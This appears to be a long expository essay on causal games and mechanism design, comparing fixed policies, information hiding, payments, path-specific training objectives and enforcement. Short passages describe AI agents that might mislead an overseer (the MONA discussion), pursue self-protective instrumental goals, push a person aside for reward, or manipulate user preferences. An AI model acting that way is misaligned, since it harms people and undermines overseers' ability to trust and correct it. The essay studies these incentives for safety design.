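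Liu and colleagues also regard the targeted agent's success at following the Hanabi convention as strong evidence that the team reached the intended equilibrium. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the agent was rewarded for following the convention and might have done so whether or not its partner had learned a best response. The task scores are better evidence of whether the partner had adapted.

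The method steers the targeted agent's policy without fixing it. In terms of Mishra and colleagues' primitive interventions, it adds a variable the agent can observe and changes the agent's payoff. The agent keeps learning, and its policy can still change in response to its teammates. The researchers could have fixed the policy by programming one Hanabi player to follow a complete set of rules and training the other player around it. They didn't compare the two approaches, so the experiments don't show which works better.

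Liu and colleagues argue that targeted intervention removes the loop between the agents' decision rules, which makes it easier for agents that learn separately to reach an equilibrium. In support, they found that separate learners with one guided agent did about as well on the navigation task as agents trained together. But by the test for strategic dependence, an extra input and an extra reward don't remove the arrow into the targeted agent's rule, because its payoff still depends on what its teammates do. In the warehouse example, A needs to consider B's policy unless the bonus exceeds 2, whereas a hard intervention on A's policy removes the arrow whatever the payoffs are.

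They measure the effect of an intervention by how much it raises the probability of the desired outcome, averaged over the equilibria the agents might reach. For instance, if the two companies would otherwise reach each of the two equilibria half the time, fixing A's policy at saving space has an effect of 1/2. They prove that some intervention doesn't lower this probability, which is trivial because doing nothing is one of the options. They also prove that a best intervention exists, but only by assuming that the probability never suddenly drops at the limit of a sequence of ever better interventions. Letchford and Conitzer's game shows why an assumption like this is necessary. If the follower breaks ties against the leader, the leader's payoff rises towards 11/3 as p approaches 2/3, but falls to 5/3 at p = 2/3. No commitment is then best, because the leader can always gain by moving p a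 little closer to 2/3.

The choice of agent can also affect how well the team does. In a version of the navigation task with one agent five times as fast as the other two, the team did slightly better when Liu and colleagues guided one of the slower agents than when they guided the fast one. They suggest that the main difficulty was coordination between the two slower agents, so making one of them more predictable helped more. In all their other experiments, they chose the targeted agent by hand, and they leave how best to choose it to future work.

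## Ways to change behaviour that leave the choice with the agent

A regulator could stop the firm in the hiring game from responding to workers' study habits without fixing the firm's policy. It could change what the firm sees when it decides, or what the firm earns from each decision, and then let both players choose for themselves.

### Hiding the degree

Suppose the regulator removes education from the application form, and both players know this before they choose their policies. Mishra and colleagues represent the change by deleting the arrow from University to Job. The firm's rule used to set one probability of hiring applicants with a degree and another for those without, but now it sets a single probability for everyone. The firm can't tell applicants apart, so it hires them all, as it did under the lottery. A degree no longer helps anyone get a job, so nobody studies. The worker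 gets 5 and the firm gets 1/2, as they would under a rule fixed at "hire everyone", but both players have chosen freely.

This works by changing what the firm can condition its decision on. If the firm can't observe the degree, it has nothing to interpret, so the arrow from Π₁ to Π₂ disappears.

The firm still responds to other things, and the result is not always good for workers. Suppose only a quarter of them are hard-working. If the firm can't see degrees, it earns −3/4 on average by hiring and −1/4 by rejecting, so it rejects everyone and workers get 0. If it can see degrees, there is an equilibrium in which all the hard workers and two-thirds of the lazy ones study, and the firm hires graduates with probability 2/5. A hard worker then gets 2/5 × 5 − 1 = 1. Compared with this equilibrium, hiding the degree lowers a hard worker's payoff from 1 to 0 and doesn't benefit the lazy workers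 or the firm.

The method also fails if something else on the form reveals the degree. If graduates have a three-year gap in their work history, the firm can treat the gap as a degree, which restores the original game. In the graph, observing an effect of University reopens the path through it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, propose using the graph to identify which information needs this sort of protection. One of their examples is a classifier for job applications that shouldn't use the candidate's ethnicity.

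Mishra and colleagues also ask when a designer can hide or reveal information without changing the strategic dependences. They call an intervention *incentive invariant* if it neither removes nor adds any. Hiding the degree is not incentive invariant. If the regulator instead leaves the degree on the form and reveals each applicant's temperament to the firm, the test for strategic dependence gives the same arrows as before. The arrow from Π₁ to Π₂ remains only because the worker's rule still affects which of the firm's plans are ever used.

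Even so, the outcome changes. The firm hires exactly the hard workers and earns 3/2 instead of 1/2. The worker gets at most 5/2, compared with at least 7/2 in every equilibrium of the original game. Incentive invariance preserves who has reason to consider whom, but not what anyone does or earns.

### Paying the firm to hire

The regulator could instead leave the form alone and pay the firm a bonus b for every hire. If an applicant is hard-working with probability q, hiring now yields 5q − 2 + b and rejecting still yields −q. The firm therefore prefers to hire if

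q > (2 − b)/6

The threshold is 1/3 without a bonus and 1/6 with a bonus of 1. If the bonus is above 2, the firm prefers to hire even an applicant it knows to be lazy, so its decision no longer depends on who goes to university. The worker stays at home and gets 5. With a bonus of 3, the firm gets 7/2, of which the regulator pays 3.

This assumes that the firm plans sensibly for cases that never come up. Otherwise the all-university equilibria remain, because a firm that never meets an applicant without a degree loses nothing by planning to reject one.

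A fine of 3 for every rejection would affect the firm's choice in the same way, since it widens the gap between hiring and rejecting by the same amount. But the firm would never reject anyone, so it would never pay the fine and would get 1/2, and the regulator would pay nothing.

Neither the bonus nor the fine removes the arrow from Π₁ to Π₂, because the graph doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs. We can use the graph to prove that hiding the degree removes the firm's incentive, but not that a bonus is large enough to remove it.

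The difference matters if the numbers change or the regulator has them wrong. Suppose the firm's loss from hiring a lazy worker rises from 2 to 5. With a bonus of 3, the firm now prefers to hire only if q is above 2/9, so it has to consider the worker's rule again. If the regulator had hidden the degree, the firm's rule would still be independent of the worker's, but the firm would now reject everyone, as it would under compulsory attendance.

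### A reward that only one player knows about

Changes in payoffs, like fixed policies, can have different effects depending on who knows about them. Mishra and colleagues show this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. The payoffs are years in jail, counted as negative numbers, with Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
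|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each prisoner does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and the total is −4. Mishra and colleagues imagine a sadistic designer who wants to make the total worse. One way is to tax mutual defection, which the prisoners would choose anyway. If each then serves just under 5 years for it, both still defect, and the total approaches −10. The prisoners act the same whether or not either knows about the tax, because it doesn't change anyone's best response.

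The designer can also do harm with a reward. Suppose Alice learns that both prisoners will go free if both cooperate, while Bob knows nothing about it. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium of the game Alice sees, and so is mutual defection. Mishra and colleagues suppose that she cooperates half the time. Bob always defects, so the expected total is

1/2 × (−5 + 0) + 1/2 × (−2 − 2) = −4.5

Adding a reward worth 2 in total has lowered the expected total by 1/2, and the designer never has to honour it.

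They say that the designer can either offer a real reward and hide it from Bob, or show Alice a false one and withdraw it before Bob chooses. Under their own algorithm, only the false reward gives a total of −4.5. If the reward is real, the algorithm settles Bob's policy before Alice hears about it. Bob defects, and Alice's best response is to defect too, so the total stays at −4. A real reward gives −4.5 only if we assume that Alice wrongly thinks Bob knows about it.

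### Promises that never have to be paid

Alice's reward is a weak inducement even if both prisoners know about it. Cooperating gets her the same as defecting if Bob cooperates, and 3 less if he defects. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study how an outsider could do better. Their *interested party* can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players trust it to keep its promises. It can't change the rules, forbid any action or make anyone pay.

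The only assumption is that nobody plays a *dominated* strategy, meaning one for which some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. A set of promises is a *k-implementation* of an outcome if, given those promises, players who avoid dominated strategies can reach only that outcome, and the interested party then pays at most k.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one, and sharing a provider halves its value:

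| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The interested party wants the two agents to use different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1 then does better with the fast provider whether agent 2 uses the fast one (13 against 4) or the slow one (6 against 2). Agent 2 does better with the slow provider whether agent 1 uses the fast one (4 against 3) or the slow one (12 against 6). Agent 1 therefore uses the fast provider and agent 2 the slow one, so the interested party pays nothing.

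For a finite game in which everyone has at least two strategies, the lowest price of implementing an outcome z is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)]

The price of z is the sum of the most that each player could gain by changing only their own action. The interested party has to pay these amounts when z occurs. It may also have to promise payments for other outcomes, but those promises cost nothing because those outcomes don't occur. Getting both agents onto the fast provider would cost 2, since each could gain 1 by leaving. An outcome has a price of zero exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, because then no player can gain by changing only their own action.

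The formula gives a price of 2 for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same as paying Alice's reward to both prisoners. However, the interested party must also promise slightly more than 3 to anyone who cooperates while the other defects. In Letchford and Conitzer's game, the outcome the leader reached by committing to B has a price of 1, which is what the leader would gain by switching to T. An outsider could therefore pay the leader 1 instead of holding it to a commitment.

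In the hiring game, "nobody studies and the firm hires everyone" is already an equilibrium, so the regulator should be able to secure it for nothing. The following two promises are enough, if the regulator can see whether anyone in the town goes to university:

- Any worker who stays away from university and doesn't get a job receives 5. Staying away is then worth 5 for certain, and a worker who studies gets at most 4.
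- If anyone does go to university, the firm receives 3 for every hire. Hiring everyone is then at least as good as any other rule, whatever workers do.

Nobody studies and the firm hires everyone, so neither payment ever falls due. The promises also rule out the all-university equilibria, which the simple bonus did not. We can now compare the interventions that leave both players free to choose:

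| Intervention | Arrow from Π₁ to Π₂ | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff | Regulator's cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the degree | Disappears | 5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bonus of 3 for every hire | Remains | 5 | 7/2 | 3 |
| Fine of 3 for every rejection | Remains | 5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The two conditional promises | Remains | 5 | 1/2 | 0 |

The free promises work only if the players believe the regulator will keep them and the regulator can observe the relevant behaviour. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that an equilibrium may not be free to implement if the players have private information. It is free here partly because the regulator wants both types of worker to do the same thing. Random policies are also harder to implement, because an outsider usually sees the action a player took but not the probabilities behind it. The formula makes it easy to calculate the cost of a single outcome, but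 finding the cheapest way to reach any one of a set of acceptable outcomes is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every game.

*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) studies a less demanding version of the problem, in which a principal with a limited budget looks for rewards under which *at least one* equilibrium has the desired property. The hiring game already has no-university equilibria, so doing nothing would meet this standard, but the players might still reach one of the other equilibria.

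### Training objectives that ignore an influence

The designer of an AI system can change what the system is trained to pursue. Adding a penalty for bad effects works only if the designer can say which effects are bad. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) considers variables for which this is hard, such as a person's political beliefs. The paper calls a variable *delicate* if it is difficult to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. It proposes to let the system optimise, but to give it no reward for anything it achieves through a delicate variable.

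Let Z be the delicate variable, a an action and ā a default action. An ordinary objective scores a by the utility it produces in total. A *path-specific objective* scores it by

U(a, Z(ā))

which is the utility a would produce if Z took the value it would have had under the default. Farquhar and colleagues count the earlier redesign of the recommender as a special case, because it rewards the system for the clicks it would get if users kept their original opinions.

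One test of the idea uses a simulated agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as though the person stayed on the path, so pushing would gain it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, which an agent with its policy fixed at "go the long way" would not do.

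This flexibility is useful when the agent makes mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acted at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushed the person in by accident. After subtracting a penalty of 11 for each push, which was hidden from the agent, this version averaged 0.9, compared with 1 for the agent that made no mistakes and −1 for the ordinary agent. An agent that kept to the long way even after an accidental push would have scored lower, because it would have collected 1 instead of 10.

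They then tried the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who liked their recommendations visited more often, and everyone became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform. They estimated how preferences would have developed by default in three ways:

- by simulating a recommender that chose articles at random;
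- by assuming that each user's favourite topic became slightly more of a favourite at every step;
- by holding preferences at their starting values.

All three reduced the drift in preferences by a similar amount, though the simulated recommender did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty developed as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, to some extent even when the recommendations were completely random. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues note that stability is hard to prove and that several earlier proposals implicitly relied on it.

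The designer also needs a causal graph and a way to estimate what would have happened under the default. A simulation can determine this, but an experiment cannot without further assumptions, except for effects within a single time step. Someone also has to decide which variables are delicate, which is partly an ethical question.

In another post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare path-specific objectives with *impact measures*, which penalise a system for changing people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. A system with such a penalty still has an incentive to control preferences, and might discourage a user from taking up a new interest. A system with a path-specific objective has no incentive to change or preserve the user's preferences. However, Ward and colleagues point out that it may still trap people in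 echo chambers, and that adding an impact measure to prevent this could bring back some of the unwanted incentives.

*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that limits incentives by time instead of by variable. The agent optimises each action only for its immediate reward and the approval of an overseer, who can consider long-term effects. The paper uses Everitt and colleagues' graphical criterion to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. This avoids having to list the delicate variables. But the agent still has an incentive to control the current state and the approval, so it could gain by misleading the overseer within a single step.

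*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) questions the aim of eliminating such incentives. It argues that any complex goal-directed system will pursue some instrumental goals, and that designers should keep these within acceptable bounds. One suggestion is to shorten a system's planning horizon, so that it has less need to acquire resources or protect itself.

### Making violations impossible or making them costly

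Researchers who design rules for groups of software agents distinguish two ways to secure compliance. *Regimentation* makes it impossible to break a rule, while *enforcement* leaves it possible but attaches consequences. *Ruling the Blocks World* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, 2009) describes both as changes to a game. Regimentation deletes the moves that lead to a violation, whereas enforcement keeps every move and changes the payoffs so that a violation becomes irrational.

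Fixing the firm's rule at "hire everyone" is an extreme form of regimentation, because it deletes every rule but one. A fine of 3 for each rejection is enforcement. The fine has to be larger if the regulator can't catch every violation. If inspectors notice only half of the rejections, the fine must exceed 4 to outweigh the loss of 2 from hiring a lazy worker.

The system can also take a middle course and allow an action only if it turns out well. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre give the example of a country that checks after three years whether someone who claimed to have emigrated really did, and reverses the tax consequences if they didn't.

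Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (2007), use chess to illustrate the choice between preventing violations and penalising them. A computer program can make it impossible to move a rook diagonally. If a perfect referee penalises illegal moves instead, a player can still make one to distract the opponent or send a signal. If the referee sometimes misses illegal moves, players can also earn a reputation for honesty. The rules of chess are the same in all three cases, but the players have different options.

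The main argument for regimentation is certainty. Nobody has to detect or punish violations, and agents can fully trust one another to follow the rule. Enforcement requires further rules about who checks and what happens to offenders, and the enforcers may break those rules too. Designers can add another layer of supervision, but they will have to keep adding layers unless they regiment one or let its violations go unpunished. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum think one layer is usually enough for software, because the designer can program the enforcers to do their job.

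The literature also gives several reasons to prefer enforcement:

- Regimentation may be impractical. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that it requires direct control over the agent or some physical barrier.
- It can make ordinary activity cumbersome. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making every courier wait while the recipient inspects the parcel, but this would slow everything down.
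- Some violations are justified, as when a driver breaks the speed limit in an emergency.
- Regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy, as both *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) and *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) note.

Enforcement works only if the agents care about the sanction. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum observe that a ban won't deter an agent that doesn't mind being excluded, and that a sophisticated agent may treat a fine as one more cost of getting what it wants. Legislators can usually guess what will deter people because people are similar enough, but software agents built by different developers may have little in common.

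In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani use ideas from mechanism design to check whether a set of rules and sanctions would produce the desired behaviour from agents who follow their own preferences. According to *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), their framework assumes that everyone's preferences are public. The 2026 paper instead lets agents have private information and treats the choice of rules as an auction design problem. Private information would also be a problem for the regulator in the hiring game if the firm alone knew how much it lost on a lazy worker, because the firm would have reason to exaggerate the loss to get a larger bonus.

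## What is lost when a fixed rule replaces a choice

A regulator that fixes the firm's hiring rule doesn't need to ask how much the firm loses on a lazy worker, so the firm has nothing to gain by exaggerating that loss. But the regulator loses the benefit of anything useful the firm knows and of any sensible change the firm would have made later. These are practical drawbacks, even if nobody values the firm's autonomy for its own sake.

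### When circumstances change

A firm that has to treat all applicants alike earns 5q − 2 per applicant by hiring them and −q by rejecting them, where q is the share of workers who are hard-working. If q falls from 1/2 to 1/5, which is below the firm's threshold of 1/3 for hiring, a firm that is free to choose switches to rejecting everyone and loses 0.2 per applicant, while a firm with its rule fixed at "hire everyone" loses 1.0.

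The average loss depends on how often such changes happen. Suppose q is 1/2 in good years and 1/5 in bad ones, and a share b of all years are bad. Compared with a firm that always picks the better rule, a firm fixed at "hire everyone" loses 4/5 per applicant in each bad year, or 4b/5 on average. A firm fixed at "reject everyone" loses 1 in each good year, or 1 − b on average. If one year in ten is bad, fixing "hire everyone" loses 0.08 per applicant. The smaller of the two average losses is largest at b = 5/9, where both rules lose 4/9, nearly as much as the 1/2 the firm earns in a good year.

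Only the firm bears this loss. In a bad year, workers get 5 under "hire everyone" and nothing if the firm switches, so a regulator who cares mostly about workers may think the loss is acceptable.

The regulator could also fix a more flexible rule, such as "hire everyone if the latest survey finds that more than a third of workers are hard-working, and otherwise reject everyone". The economists Kydland and Prescott handle uncertainty this way in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), where a policy can depend on whatever the policymaker can observe. In a causal game, we would have to add the survey as a variable with an arrow to Job. The regulator could then fix the whole rule with a single hard intervention.

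This works for changes that somebody foresaw and can measure. If the loss from hiring a lazy worker rises from 2 to 5, as in the earlier example, the right threshold becomes 5/9, but the fixed rule still uses 1/3.

### Knowledge that only the agent has

An agent may also know something that the outsider never learns. Suppose two people want the same painting. Its value to each is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own value. If an outsider makes both bid the same amount, the seller has to pick the winner at random, and the painting is worth 1/2 to the winner on average.

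In a *second-price auction*, the higher bidder wins but pays the other person's bid. Your bid then affects whether you win but not what you pay. If you bid more than your value, you may win at a price above what the painting is worth to you. If you bid less, you may lose when you could have bought it at a good price. So bidding your value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the other person does, and the painting goes to whoever values it more. The chance that both values are below t is t², so the average of the higher value is

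∫₀¹ (1 − t²) dt = 2/3

Fixing the bids therefore reduces the winner's average value by 1/6. The loss grows with the number of bidders, because the highest of n bidders' values averages n/(n + 1), while a random winner's value still averages 1/2. With nine bidders, the loss is 2/5.

Even rough information would help the outsider a lot. Suppose it can tell whether each bidder's value is above or below 1/2, and makes anyone above 1/2 bid more than anyone below. With two bidders, there is a 3/4 chance that at least one value is above 1/2, in which case the winner's value averages 3/4. Otherwise it averages 1/4. The overall average is 5/8, which recovers three-quarters of the loss.

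### Rules that nobody can check

Fixing both policies at "bid your value" seems to be an easy way to avoid the loss. The painting then goes to the person who values it more, and the average is 2/3 again. The definition of do(Π = π) allows this, since a policy may depend on anything the agent observes.

A rule that people must bid their true value can be hard to enforce. In a second-price auction, bidders would follow this rule anyway, so fixing it adds nothing. But if the winner pays their own bid, an honest bidder gains nothing by winning, and without the rule both people would bid half their value in equilibrium. An outsider who has ordered honest bidding and sees a bid of 0.4 can't tell whether it comes from an honest person with a value of 0.4 or a dishonest one with a value of 0.8.

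The rules that an outsider might impose in the hiring game differ in the same way:

| Rule | What the outsider must observe to enforce it |
|---|---|
| Worker always goes to university | Attendance |
| Worker goes with probability 1/2 | Attendance and the result of the draw |
| Worker goes only if lazy | Attendance and temperament |
| Firm hires graduates only | Degrees and job offers |
| Bidder always bids 1/2 | The bid |
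| Bidder bids their value | The bid and the value |

The council can run the lottery by drawing the names itself. But to run the remedial scheme, which sends only lazy workers to university, it has to find out who is lazy. It can't learn this from attendance figures, because half of all workers go to university under the lottery, the remedial scheme, and a rule that only hard-working workers go.

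Controlling the agent directly doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose each person bids through a computer program, and the outsider fixes the program's policy at "bid the owner's value". If the owner types in that value, an owner who expects to pay their own bid will type in half the true value, so the bid still depends on a choice the outsider hasn't fixed.

An outsider can impose the policy in do(Π = π) only if they can check the agent's actions against the rule's inputs, or if they control both the device that applies the rule and the information it receives. Otherwise, the notation describes behaviour that someone would have to bring about by other means, such as changing who pays what. A comparison showing that the rule "bid your value" does as well as the auction is therefore misleading, because the rule assumes that people reveal their values, which the auction gives them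 a reason to do.

### The agent's inclination as evidence

An outsider can sometimes infer what an agent knows from what the agent is inclined to do. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows how much a fixed rule can lose by ignoring the agent's inclinations. In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. An *unobserved confounder* is a hidden factor that influences both the choice and the payoff.

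Their example is a casino with two new slot machines. The casino has found that two facts together predict which machine a gambler will pick: whether the gambler is drunk, and whether the machine's lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know this about themselves. Sensors in the machines detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the chance of winning accordingly:

| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on it | Chance on the other machine |
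|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four cases are equally common, so gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%. Inspectors test this by paying random gamblers to play a machine chosen at random. Half of these gamblers end up on the machine they wouldn't have picked, so the inspectors measure a win rate of exactly 30% and the casino passes.

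Suppose somebody wants to help the gamblers by fixing their policy. Always playing machine 1, always playing machine 2 and tossing a coin each win 30% of the time, which is twice as often as the gamblers win on their own. But playing whichever machine they are *not* inclined to play wins 45% of the time. No rule could do better, even one based on both the lights and the gambler's drunkenness.

The usual way to choose an action a is to maximise the average payoff from imposing it on everybody, E[Y | do(X = a)]. Bareinboim and colleagues propose to maximise

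E[Y_a | X = x]

instead, where x is what the agent is about to do and Y_a is the payoff the agent would get from doing a. For someone about to play machine 1, this is 15% for machine 1 and 45% for machine 2. We can learn the first figure by watching people play. To learn the second, we have to stop people who are about to play, note which machine they had in mind, and only then assign them one at random. An ordinary randomised trial skips the middle step, so it finds no difference between the machines.

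Three versions of a standard learning algorithm were tested in simulations of 1,000 plays each and compared by how many wins each missed, relative to a player who knew the hidden factors. The version that ignored the player's inclinations missed about 150, as expected from winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. A version that treated the inclination as an extra input missed 11. The proposed method, which also started out knowing how often people win when they follow their inclinations, missed about 1.

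The method depends on gamblers' inclinations continuing to indicate which machines will pay out. If gamblers started to play against their inclinations, the casino would be paying out 45% and would have a strong reason to reprogram the machines. The simulations leave this out because they keep the casino's policy fixed. In a causal game, the casino would be another player, and we would have to solve for its policy again.

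### When a machine replaces a person

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, extend the idea to a sequence of decisions. A physician sees a patient regularly and decides each time whether to give a drug, based on the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth. A hospital wants to replace the physician with a machine that has an exact model of how the treatment works but, for privacy reasons, has no access to the patient's mood or wealth. The paper models this as an intervention that replaces the physician's policy with the machine's.

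The physician in this example is worse than a coin toss. Averaging the probabilities in the paper's appendix gives the following chances that the patient is healthy after a visit:

| Corticosteroid level | Same treatment for every patient | Physician's choice | Opposite of the physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 25% | 85% |
| High | 45% | 15% | 75% |

Without the physician, the machine can't tell which patients need the drug, and giving it to everyone works as well as giving it to no one. It can gain a little by keeping patients at the low level, where their chances are better. In the simulations, the physician scored 19 on average, random treatment 49 and the machine 50. A machine that was told the physician's intended choice before deciding scored 79 by always doing the opposite, because that choice reveals the patient's hidden condition even though it is usually wrong.

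Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy with access to the human's intended action is never worse than the best policy without it, since the machine can always ignore that information. They also prove that the two policies are equally good if the human's decision depends only on things the machine also observes. In that case, the machine could work out the human's decision for itself, so replacing the human loses nothing.

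They also overstate the case when they call human advice indispensable whenever the human responds to something hidden from the machine. A physician might prescribe more drugs on rainy days. If rain has no effect on the patients, a machine that can't see the weather loses nothing by ignoring the physician. As with strategic dependence, the arrow shows only that a loss is possible.

Human attention is limited, so the improvement was also calculated for a machine that can consult the physician only part of the time. With a limit of 10% of the time, the machine achieved about 11% of the possible improvement over working alone. With a limit of 50% it achieved 46%, and with 90% it achieved 88%. In this example, then, no small set of cases benefited much more from consultation than the rest.

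The results assume that the physician keeps giving the same advice. A physician who learned that the machine always does the opposite of what they advise might start to recommend the opposite of what they believed. The machine would then make the wrong choices until it learned the new pattern.

The same kind of loss occurs in Lee and Bareinboim's example, where controlling two actions did worse than controlling one, because the second action naturally responds to a coin the controller can't see. Their graphical tests can narrow down the options before anyone knows the probabilities. Of the 15 ways to choose which of the two actions to control and what each may depend on, all but two are either redundant or never better than some alternative. The remaining two each control only one action.

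### Agents who make mistakes

The gamblers and the physician are also examples of when to override someone's choice. If nobody can record their inclinations, even a coin toss does better than letting them choose. The best policy uses the inclination without following it, but when the inclination can't be recorded, a fixed rule that ignores it may be the best one available.

We can work out how often an agent must err before a fixed rule is better. Return to the firm that faces one bad year in ten, and suppose it misjudges the year with probability e and then picks the wrong rule. A mistake costs it 1 in a good year and 4/5 in a bad one, so on average its mistakes cost

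e × (9/10 × 1 + 1/10 × 4/5) = 0.98e

Fixing "hire everyone" lowers the firm's expected payoff by 0.08 compared with choosing correctly every year. The fixed rule is therefore better if a firm free to choose would misjudge more than about 8% of years. If half of all years were bad, the fixed rule would lower the payoff by 0.4 and a free firm's mistakes would lower it by 0.9 times the share of years it misjudged, so the fixed rule would be better only if the firm misjudged more than 44% of years.

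Studies of people working with algorithms have mixed results. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that keeping a human in the loop increased the uptake of algorithmic recommendations but made the decisions less accurate. This is compatible with Zhang and Bareinboim's first result, which applies to a machine that makes the best possible use of advice, not to a human who can overrule it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research in which people got better results when they could override an algorithm's mistaken recommendations. The summary adds that this is more feasible when people have experience making the decisions without an automated system. Such people are more likely to know something the algorithm doesn't.

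### Agents who can't keep a promise

A fixed rule can also do better than an agent who makes no mistakes. Kydland and Prescott consider a government that shares its citizens' aims and knows exactly what its policies will do. They argue that it can still do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule, because people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do later.

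One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people do build there, the government's best option is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People know this, so they build unless a law forbids it. If the government could never build dams, rational people would stay away. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, it would be most efficient to let everybody copy it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

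Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the natural rate is 5%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government wants to minimise x² + 4u, where x is inflation and u is unemployment, both in per cent. Whatever people expect, an extra point of inflation reduces the second term by 4, so the government does best to set inflation at 2%:

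| Government | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Value of x² + 4u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule of no inflation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Surprises people who trusted the rule | 0 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Chooses freely, and people know it | 2 | 2 | 5 | 24 |

The government would most like to surprise people with inflation, but they know its aims and won't be fooled. If it is free to choose, it ends up with higher inflation than under the rule and the same unemployment. It therefore gains by committing to the rule, as the leader does by committing in a Stackelberg game. Being unable to adapt helps the government because people who hear of its rule change what they do in its favour. The firm gets no such benefit to offset its loss in a bad year, because promising to hire workers can't make them more hard-working.

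Even without a fixed rule, concern for its reputation can keep a government to the good policy. Stokey (2003) explains in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that this can happen if the situation repeats and the players are patient enough. People trust the government until it departs from the policy, and then they expect high inflation.

Another of her arguments for rules is that some governments are incompetent, greedy or short-sighted. In her model, power passes at random between a far-sighted government and a short-sighted one. A simple rule can be worthwhile if the short-sighted government is likely enough to hold office, because a good rule restricts it a great deal while changing the far-sighted government's policy only slightly.

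Reputation has the same problem as the order to bid honestly, since people can hold a government only to what they can observe. Stokey discusses a model by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe in which a central bank can target either the exchange rate or the growth of the money supply. Both affect inflation, as do chance events. The public sees the exchange rate but has to infer money growth from inflation, so under a money growth target it sometimes punishes a bank that has done nothing wrong. A bank that can bind itself chooses whichever target keeps inflation steadier. A bank that has to rely on its reputation prefers to target the exchange rate, even if this makes inflation somewhat more variable, because people can check whether it has kept its word.

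## The objection that the agent's own choice is bypassed

Imagine a regulator who knows everything the firm knows, can check whether the firm obeys, and never picks the wrong rule. Fixing the firm's hiring policy would then have none of the practical drawbacks described so far, but someone might still object that the firm should decide for itself. Mishra and colleagues raise an objection of this kind in passing. They suggest forcing the firm to reject every candidate, then remark that this goes somewhat against the "spirit" of mechanism design, which seeks to influence behaviour "without undermining an agent's ability to make their own rational choices". They don't develop the remark, and it could mean any of three things:

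- Fixing a policy isn't what mechanism designers do.
- Mechanism designers don't usually have the power to do it.
- Fixing a policy wrongs the agent.

### What designers do and what they can do

Mechanism designers usually set the rules and payoffs of a game and let self-interested agents choose their own policies. If an outsider fixes everyone's policy, self-interest no longer affects what the agents do, so it would be odd to call the result mechanism design. But this objection is only about the name, and a regulator could accept it and still fix the policy. Mishra and colleagues also describe the field as modifying a game to bring about a desired social outcome or behaviour, which is broad enough to include fixing policies.

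Whether designers have the power to fix an agent's policy depends on the case. A regulator could fix the firm's rule by having someone reprogram its hiring system. That may be easier than many interventions that override nobody. For example, Mishra and colleagues imagine moving the hiring game to *EffortVille*, a town where everyone is hard-working. The firm hires everyone it sees there, so workers are certain to get a job in every equilibrium. Either they all stay at home and get a payoff of 5, or they all study and get 4. (Mishra and colleagues' list of these equilibria seems to swap the worker's two actions.) Moving the game to EffortVille fixes nobody's policy, but designers typically can't intervene on chance variables such as temperament.

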